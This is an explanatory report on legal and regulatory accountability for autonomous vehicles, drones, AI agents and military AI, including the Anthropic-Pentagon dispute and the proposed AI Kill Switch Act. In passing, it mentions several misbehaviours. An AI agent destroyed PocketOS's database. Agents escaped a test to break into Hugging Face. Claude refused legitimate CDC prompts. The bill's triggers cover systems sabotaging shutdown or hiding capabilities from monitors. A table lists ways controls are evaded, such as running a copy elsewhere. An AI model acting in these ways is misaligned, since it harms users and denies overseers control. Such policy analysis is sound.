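California threatened to stop Tesla from selling cars there for 30 days. In November 2023 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused the company of misleading advertising. Since May 2021 Tesla had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for systems that a driver must supervise. California law forbids carmakers to publish claims that they know, or should know with reasonable care, are misleading, so the DMV didn't need to prove fraud.

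A judge proposed suspending both Tesla's manufacturing licence and its dealer licence for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the word in its Californian marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already renamed the other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

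Tesla went further than it had to and in January dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. Electrek (2026) points out that this also steered buyers toward Full Self-Driving, which Tesla was moving to a $99 monthly subscription. The threat probably hastened the change, but Tesla also had a commercial reason to make it.

Tesla then sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV produced no evidence of real confusion and that buyers see repeated warnings, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. The DMV could act on the advertisements themselves, but buyers who sued as a class had to show that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement. They couldn't, so an appeals court broke up their class action in October 2026, as Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*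 reports.

The marketing changed nearly five years after the advertisements began. It is not known whether drivers now watch the road more. The name may matter, since in a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 48 per cent of people thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33 per cent or fewer for other carmakers' systems. But owners who learned their habits under the old name still have the same cars.

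### Senior managers

A company's fine falls mainly on its shareholders, few of whom have any say in how it staffs a test car. The manager who saved money by removing the second operator may have collected a bonus and left by the time the company is fined. Personal liability would still apply to that manager, and it would give colleagues a reason to object before they approve such a decision.

In some fields, American law already allows managers to be convicted without proof that they intended any offence. In *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to. He was fined 250 dollars. In Britain, under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, managers are guilty of their company's offence if they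 consented to it, connived at it or allowed it through neglect.

If the law punished whoever held the title of safety manager, a company could choose its scapegoat in advance. At Uber, the head of operations would have been the obvious defendant, even if someone else had decided to cut the crews. Liability should therefore fall on whoever had the power to make the decision and the money to carry it out.

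Managers who fear prosecution may also stop asking questions or hide what they learn. One answer is to punish concealment more severely than the original mistake. Joe Sullivan, once Uber's head of security, hid a 2016 data theft from the Federal Trade Commission. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the agency and concealing a crime, and he received three years' probation. One of Cruise's penalties was also for a false report. A law could also give a defence to managers who look for problems, report them promptly and pay for the repair.

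### The retribution gap

John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), observes that people who suffer a serious wrong usually want someone punished, not just made to pay compensation. As robots cause more harm, people will more often look for someone to punish. But the robot is not a fitting target, and its makers and operators may not have done anything bad enough to deserve punishment. Danaher calls the result a retribution gap.

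A retribution gap differs from a liability gap because money can't close it. Danaher fears that courts will punish scapegoats to satisfy the demand for retribution, or that people will lose faith in the law if that demand isn't met. He also sees the gap as an opportunity for those who want the law to rely less on retribution.

Lorena Ochoa, Alcazar Lopez's widow, told reporters that Riad's probation was unfair and that Tesla should be punished too, according to Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023). In the same article, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says that drivers should be held accountable for failing to control a two-ton vehicle, but that nothing suggests Riad meant to kill anyone.

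Neither Gardena nor Tempe is a clear example of Danaher's gap, because people were at fault in both cases, though their faults seemed small beside the deaths. The same is true of many ordinary road accidents, where courts punish the carelessness rather than the whole loss. A clearer example would be a machine that kills someone after everyone involved took reasonable care. An honest prosecutor would then bring no charge, however much the family wanted one.

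### Whether penalties change behaviour

Daniel Nagin's review of criminological research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), concludes that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Enforcement against phone use at the wheel fits this finding. When police in Hartford, Connecticut, ran well-advertised ticketing campaigns in 2010 and 2011, the share of drivers holding a phone to their ear fell from 6.8 to 2.9 per cent. A similar campaign in Syracuse, New York, had a weaker effect.

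Small fines can increase the behaviour they are meant to deter. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents thought of the extra time as something they could buy. A company might likewise treat a modest fine for late crash reports as a fee for extra time.

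There is little evidence on how penalties affect people who run or supervise autonomous systems. Uber's threat of dismissal didn't keep Vasquez's attention on the road, but nobody knows how many of her colleagues it influenced. Experts described Riad's prosecution as a warning to other drivers, but nobody seems to have studied whether they heeded it. Tesla's lockouts are a mild penalty imposed within seconds, but McGee and the drivers in the Insurance Institute's study found ways round them.

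Companies change after a disaster, but it is hard to tell which pressure caused the change. Uber put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It made these changes after a death, a suspension by Arizona's governor and a federal investigation, but without a conviction or a fine. The California case shows the clearest link between a threatened penalty and a change in conduct, though that change required little of the company.

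Researchers could get better evidence from the warnings and lockouts that many cars already record. If carmakers published the rates per mile, researchers could compare the months before and after a well-publicised conviction. They would still have to check that drivers were watching the road and not just holding the wheel.

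## Licences, contracts and technical limits on operators

Fines and prosecutions come after somebody has been hurt. Nobody had to approve the grocery company before it sent forty robots onto the pavement, so officials may not ask how it staffs its control room until they investigate the broken wrist. If the company needed a licence, they would ask before the robots went out. Makers can also build limits into a machine, and suppliers can write them into a contract.

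### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides a driver's job among several people and companies. It applies to vehicles that pass a self-driving test, which requires them to be able to drive safely and legally, in stated places and circumstances, without anyone monitoring them in case they need to step in. A car that needs a supervising driver fails the test however well it drives, and that driver remains responsible for how it drives.

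The transport secretary authorises a vehicle only for the places and circumstances in which it passes the test, so an authorisation might cover motorways but not towns. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for it, called the authorised self-driving entity, which will probably be the carmaker or the software developer. The company has to keep the vehicle up to the test's standard, and it must be reputable, financially sound and competent. Its name goes on a public register, where an injured pedestrian could look up which company to pursue.

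A vehicle that travels with nobody in charge will also need a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. The operator must meet similar standards of reputation, finance and competence. Under a rule like this, the grocery company might have had to show before its first delivery that one employee could look after ten robots.

Under the Act, the person in the driving seat while the system drives is the user-in-charge. They have immunity for how the car drives, so they commit no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. They must still insure the car, see that children wear seat belts, and stay awake and fit to drive. The car can issue a demand that they take over, but it must give them enough time, keep driving safely until then and handle the situation if they don't respond. Someone who ignores the demand loses the immunity when the time runs out. The immunity would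 not have protected Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe, because Uber was paying her to watch the road.

The Act's safety standard is at least that of a careful and competent human driver, and it is hard to show in advance that a vehicle meets it. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was safer than human drivers. If a fleet covers n miles without a death, there is 95 per cent confidence that its true death rate is below about 3/n. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that its rate was lower.

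Regulators can't wait that long, so they depend heavily on what companies tell them. The Act makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, with an aggravated offence if someone dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers can be liable as well as the company. A report like Cruise's is an obvious candidate for prosecution. The transport secretary can also suspend an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, or on suspicion while making enquiries, without proving that anyone was careless.

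Most of this is not yet in operation. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services, which provides a legal route for self-driving taxis and buses, took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). But the transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle as self-driving until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. Consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

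### Drone categories in the European Union

Britain's Act requires authorisation for every self-driving vehicle. The EU's drone rules, which have applied since the end of 2020, require permission only for riskier flights.

| Category | Typical flight | What the operator needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A drone under 25 kg, within the pilot's sight and below 120 metres | Usually registration and an online test |
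| Specific | Parcel delivery beyond the pilot's sight | Approval based on a risk assessment, or a declaration that the flight fits a standard scenario |
| Certified | Carrying passengers | A certified drone, a certified operator and, where there is a pilot, a licence |

In the open category, class labels from C0 to C4 help determine how close a drone may come to people. A C0 drone weighs less than 250 grams and may fly over passers-by, though not over crowds. A C2 drone can weigh up to 4 kilograms and must normally stay 30 metres from people not involved in the flight, or 5 metres in a low-speed mode. In the specific category, operators estimate how many people a falling drone could hit and how likely it is to meet another aircraft. They must produce more evidence of safety as the combined risk rises.

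This puts little burden on hobbyists and lets officials concentrate on the dangerous flights. But operators choose their own category. The open category forbids dropping anything from a drone, yet nobody checks before take-off, so licensing works best on businesses that have something to lose if they break the rules.

### Limits built into the machine

A technical limit can restrain an operator who has never read the rules, but each common kind also hinders people who are doing nothing wrong.

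| Limit | What it measures or blocks | Cost to legitimate users | How people defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring with lockout | Measures hands on the wheel or direction of gaze, and disables the automation after repeated lapses | False warnings, and a camera in the car | Nudging or weighting the wheel |
| Geographic limit | Compares the machine's position with a map and blocks use outside permitted areas | Delays for people with permission to enter | Modified software or false satellite signals |
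| Confirmation | Holds chosen actions until a person approves | Interruptions | Approving without reading, or switching it off |
| Shutdown | Stops the machine or cuts off access to it | Loss of service for everyone who relies on it | Running a copy somewhere else |

Since July 2026, every new car in the EU has needed a system that warns distracted drivers. Above 50 kilometres an hour, it must warn a driver who has looked away for about three and a half seconds, but it does not have to lock the driver out of any feature. The Insurance Institute's experiments showed that drivers adapt quickly to monitoring, so the length of a lockout is important. George McGee could end his lockout by parking for a moment. A week-long lockout would have been harder to ignore, although it might also have punished anyone who shared his car.

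In January 2025 the drone maker DJI replaced its geographic blocks on flights near American airports and other sensitive sites with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. DJI said that the blocks had delayed rescue services, and that the pilot is responsible for flying legally. Determined users had long been able to buy modifications that removed the blocks, but most pilots wouldn't go to that trouble, and careless ones can do serious damage. Days before the change, a hobbyist's drone put a hole in the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles.

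Requiring a person to confirm an AI agent's actions works well when the agent rarely has to ask. A request to approve the deletion of PocketOS's database would probably have saved it. But someone who has approved two hundred harmless requests that day may approve the next one without reading it. In 2025 Anthropic's engineers reported that they had cut such requests by 84 per cent in their own use by confining the company's programming agent to certain folders and internet connections, within which it could work freely. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require consumer agents to have documented permission that is limited in scope and that the user can withdraw, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

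Stopping a machine is not always safe. A delivery robot can halt safely, but a drone that loses power falls, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian by pulling over after the collision. Shutdown can also come too late, as at PocketOS, where the agent did its damage in nine seconds.

### Terms of use for AI models

AI suppliers combine technical limits with contracts. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government, describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Training makes the model more likely to follow human values and intentions. Other software detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes. The third is a usage policy, in which customers agree not to use Claude for certain purposes.

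A supplier that discovers a breach can suspend the customer's account. This achieves little if the customer can open another one, so some suppliers check identities. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued document before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface. Such checks exclude people without an accepted document, and they don't stop a verified customer from giving others access.

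Strict limits on everyone would also obstruct experts with good reasons to ask dangerous-sounding questions. In 2025 the standard version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service. Suppliers therefore offer different tiers of access. Anthropic provides the Claude Gov models to national-security customers, and by January 2026 its policy for the Department of Defense allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence.

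This tier gives the most freedom to a customer that the supplier can't monitor. Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic also can't directly see how the department uses the model and has no technical means of enforcing the policy, so a ban on autonomous weapons in that contract would depend on the department's willingness to comply.

Nearly all of these controls weaken once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without an account, so the developer cannot monitor prompts or suspend users. Users can also train the model further until it stops refusing requests. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, says his shutdown bill leaves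 out such models because people download the weights and change whatever they like.

The developer can still attach a licence, but must find and sue anyone who breaks it. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on one. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which have some control because they can keep logs and close accounts. The cost of hardware is little obstacle to a government or a well-funded criminal group.

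### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic. That autumn the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude's use with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of these restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

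According to the court order's undisputed account of a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might expose the government to sabotage or spying. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

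Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designations followed in early March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may decline the military's business, but argues that it can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The government also feared that a restricted model might fail during an operation.

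Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also said it had never objected to a particular military operation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which it produced after two of the three actions it was defending. It had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin also thought that a government that truly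 feared sabotage would not have threatened to compel the company to supply the product, or kept negotiating a contract with it.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law's definition of a supply chain risk does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

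Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic warns that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

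A supplier can bind a government only if the government accepts its terms, as the department did until 2025. Lin agreed that the department may choose whatever supplier it likes. The courts were deciding whether the government may also penalise the supplier for refusing. Thayer's argument is a good reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't justify the penalty, because Anthropic's offer to help with the change would have left every military decision with the government.

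The fear of a sudden failure deserves more weight for a model's trained refusals than for the usage policy. The policy could not have stopped an operation, because Anthropic had no means of enforcing it remotely. Trained refusals could stop one, as the disease-control agency found with the commercial version, though the department could test for them before relying on Claude.

Anthropic's role as a supplier also supports its restriction on autonomous weapons better than its restriction on surveillance. A maker that declares its product unfit for autonomous weapons is following safety standards that apply to every maker, and it would share the blame if it knew of the danger and kept quiet. The surveillance restriction depends more on the company's opinion of what the law ought to forbid. That opinion may be sound, but Congress is better placed to impose it, and a statute would bind every supplier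 and the department itself.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government its own power to stop an AI system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. The bill covers systems that took more than 100 million dollars' worth of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least 500 million dollars from them in the previous year.

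The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to find that at least one of these things had happened outside structured testing:

- somebody or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least 100 million dollars of damage;
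- the system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The response would have to be proportionate. Regulators would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one capability or move its users to an earlier version. These options matter because a hospital or a power company might depend on the system.

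A company that defied an order could face a civil penalty of up to 20 million dollars a day, and other breaches could cost up to 2 million a day. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, 25 days of defiance could cost a year's revenue from the system. A company earning 50 billion dollars a year might choose to pay rather than comply, because the maximum penalty would be about a seventh of its daily revenue.

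The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to the appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. A government that had fallen out with a supplier could therefore badly damage it before any judge looked at the evidence, so the required finding needs to be precise.

The loss-of-control test is not precise enough. It sets no minimum amount of harm, so the deletion at PocketOS might meet it. But the exclusion for structured testing could leave out the Hugging Face break-in, which Lieu's office cites as a reason for the bill. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke in. The bill's definition of red-teaming, one form of structured testing, requires a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. The bill doesn't define other forms of structured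 testing, though, and OpenAI could argue that its test was still under way.

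## Supervising operators, from human oversight to military command

A licence or a shutdown order helps only if somebody notices that a system or its operator is going wrong. At the grocery company, the employee who watches ten robots has that job. Somebody also needs to supervise the company, which decided that one person could watch ten robots.

### What a supervisor needs

The employee needs information, such as a picture of what each robot's sensors detect, and enough time to act on it (half a second is too little). The employee also needs competence, which comes from learning what the robots do badly and practising how to stop them, and the authority to stop a robot without first asking a manager. The employee should also be independent of people who gain when the robots keep moving, since a supervisor who earns a bonus for punctual deliveries has a reason to hesitate to stop them.

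The EU AI Act addresses some of these needs for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires makers to design systems that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires deployers to choose suitable people to oversee them. Neither duty applies before December 2027.

| What a supervisor needs | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output | How much detail is enough |
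| Time | Nothing explicit, though deployers must give "necessary support" | How many machines one person may watch |
| Competence | Supervisors with the necessary competence and training | Any test or certificate |
| Authority | Power to disregard an output or stop the system | Whether an employer may punish a needless stop |
| Independence | Nothing general, though two people must usually verify a biometric match separately | Whether a supervisor's pay may depend on speed |

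A company could therefore formally comply by giving a trained employee a stop button and forty robots to watch, while paying that employee a bonus for speed. Under Article 14, supervisors should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but this awareness doesn't give them more time to check it.

### Evidence that oversight often fails

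Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms. The overseer may then become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the algorithm fails. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

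Later experiments support his doubts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 per cent among the least experienced and about 46 per cent among the most experienced.

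Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people images in a simulated drone mission and asked them to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The participants were not soldiers, and because the images disappeared quickly, they had little besides the robot's opinion to rely on. A targeting officer may have more evidence but can be just as short of time.

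Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both. A human check is therefore most valuable where the supervisor has information the machine lacks. For example, the employee at the screen may know that a school is letting out early, but probably can't judge braking distances better than the robot.

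### Making supervision work

Designers can change when a supervisor sees the machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried interfaces that made people wait for the advice, ask for it or make their own decision first. People followed bad advice less often with these designs than when the program only explained its recommendations. They liked the most effective designs least, so an employer who lets staff choose the interface may lose the benefit.

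Supervisors can also check a sample of past decisions carefully instead of glancing at all of them. If 3 per cent of a system's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of including at least one error. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the chance is about 1 per cent, so a sample of this size would probably miss a rare error, even a disastrous one.

Supervisors need artificial practice for rare events. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Airport-security agencies insert pictures of imaginary weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners in practice and let managers see who misses them. The grocery company could similarly send its supervisors simulated emergencies.

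Separating duties helps keep supervision independent. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, one of its traders in Singapore, hid his losses. He could hide them because he also ran the office that recorded his trades. Uber's test division made a similar mistake when it left safety to its head of operations.

An outside inspector is more independent still, provided the company doesn't choose and pay the inspector. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which auditors were instead randomly assigned, paid from a common fund and spot-checked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment covered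 only pollution audits, but a company that hires its own AI auditor gives that auditor the same reason to be lenient.

### Command responsibility

The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. Armed forces have much older rules on supervision, because commanders arm troops and send them out of sight. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities his troops committed in the Philippines, without clear proof that he had ordered or even known of them.

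Courts and treaties have since defined the doctrine more carefully. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes if three things are true:

- The commander had effective control over them, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Rank alone is not enough.
- The commander knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known.
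- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes, or to refer them for investigation.

The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. A commander's distance from the troops can make this hard to prove. The court convicted the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 for crimes his troops committed in the Central African Republic. The appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the limits on what he could do from another country.

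Suppose a commander sends out an armed drone that chooses targets within a set area, and it mistakes a farm truck for a military vehicle and kills a family. The commander had effective control if an officer could have recalled the drone. Test reports showing the same mistake would help prove the commander's knowledge. But the doctrine of command responsibility holds commanders liable for someone else's crime. A drone can't form the intent that a crime requires, and if its human operator acted lawfully, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

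The commander might still be directly guilty, because launching a weapon knowing that it can't tell civilians from soldiers can itself be a war crime. Guilt is harder to establish if the commander never read the test reports. A commander who ignores reports that soldiers are committing murder can be convicted because they should have known. But for a commander's own crimes, the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so having ignored reports that a weapon was killing civilians may be a defence. National military law can punish the neglect, but usually as a lesser offence.

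Legislators could remove this difference by making it a crime to neglect a weapon that then kills unlawfully. The duty to punish would become a duty to withdraw the weapon, report the deaths and correct the fault. Judges can't safely make this change themselves, because the Rome Statute forbids them to extend crimes by analogy.

### Dog handlers, programmers and states

The philosopher Deane Baker compares autonomous weapons with military dogs. A dog chooses its own movements, nobody can predict it completely, and no court can try it. Yet nobody thinks a bite leaves a gap in responsibility. Armies train and test the animal, pair it with a handler who knows its habits, and hold the handler responsible for releasing it.

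The comparison with dogs is a good answer to the claim that unpredictability alone makes responsibility impossible. It works best for a few weapons used nearby by people who have trained with them. A handler releases one dog and can usually call it back, while a commander may launch hundreds of drones at targets beyond the horizon. A software update can also change every drone's behavior overnight.

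Bo considers the programmers, whose work comes earlier, and crimes committed with a weapon rather than by it. The programmers' responsibility may depend on where the mistake arose. If a self-driving car misidentifies an object because of a badly designed algorithm, its programmers could be criminally responsible. If someone else labelled the training images wrongly, Bo thinks the programmers arguably could not foresee the result. Some of the same risks arise with weapons. Bo's view of labelling errors seems generous, because programmers know that large datasets contain mistakes and can check a sample.

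Prosecuting a weapon's programmers would be harder than prosecuting a car's. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and the programmers may have finished their work years before the war began. As Bo acknowledges, "programmer" also covers many people, including developers, data labellers and component makers. Each may have known only part of what went wrong.

A state can be responsible even if none of these people is guilty. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin (2022) explains that international law doesn't generally require proof of a state's intent or fault, but it does require human conduct, since a state acts only through people. If an operator has no real influence over what a system does, the relevant conduct is the decision to adopt or deploy it. A state that breaks the law must stop the violation, make reparation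 and, where appropriate, guarantee that it won't repeat the violation.

Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states. The argument is persuasive about whose conduct counts as the state's, but a victim also has to show that the state broke a rule. Many rules of war require only feasible precautions. If an army tested its drone thoroughly and could not have foreseen the attack on the farm truck, it may have broken no rule and may owe the family nothing. Boutin suggests that countries discuss strict liability, which would need new law. Victims also often have no court in which to sue a foreign state.

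State responsibility can begin before anyone fires a weapon. In Boutin's account, a government that buys a system has to ask how it works and test it, and ignorance is no excuse if it failed to do so. A government that supplies targets to an ally may share responsibility if it learns that the ally is attacking them without adequate human checks.

### Legal reviews and Directive 3000.09

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires countries to determine, while studying, developing or buying a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For the drone, lawyers would ask whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians, in what surroundings, and how its makers tested this. They would have to repeat the review after any update that changed the answers. Countries don't have to publish their reviews, so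 outsiders can rarely tell how thorough the reviews were.

The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. In January 2023, the Department of Defense rewrote Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must operate within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, stop or request further instructions.

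A US defence department directive requires senior officials to approve most new weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before use. Exceptions include defences against sudden missile attacks on bases and ships, provided an operator supervises them. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the approvals for urgent military need. The directive is department policy, so the department's leaders can change it without a vote in Congress, although a 2023 law requires them to report any change within 30 days.

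The directive's special approvals mostly do not cover software that recommends targets to people. Boutin argues that Article 36 reviews should cover such software as a "means or method of warfare". She also warns that the software's recommendations come so quickly that an officer's approval may mean little.

### The negotiations in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the latest review conference, which ended on 21 November. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so opposition from countries including the United States and Russia blocked the start of negotiations on a binding treaty.

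They instead gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. The Swiss chair called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate for a treaty.

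Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* makes support look firmer than it is. According to JURIST, the count includes states that are merely open to negotiating such an instrument. Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as countries did for landmines and cluster munitions. It would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, but it might still make autonomous weapons less acceptable.

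A UN definition cited in the same report covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A treaty limited to such weapons would not cover a strike that a person approved based on a computer-generated recommendation.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an explosion destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the findings of a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. Σγούρδου (2026) relays to Greek readers CNN's account of warnings inside the US military. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes the role of Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir.

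| Question | What sources have reported | What remains disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who hit the school? | The Associated Press found that at least one US missile did | The US government has not directly accepted responsibility |
| How many people died? | Iranian state media said 168, most of them children | There is no final count, and the UN mission's totals imply at least 156 |
| Was the school the target? | The mission concluded that the missile was aimed at the building | Washington rejects the mission's report, and nobody has publicly established why the school was a target |
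| Did anyone know of the danger? | CNN reported that personnel ignored warnings about old data in the target database | Who received the warnings, and whether they concerned this school |
| What did AI contribute? | Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Whether it proposed the school or made anyone less careful |

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Stale Imagery* report of September 2026. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

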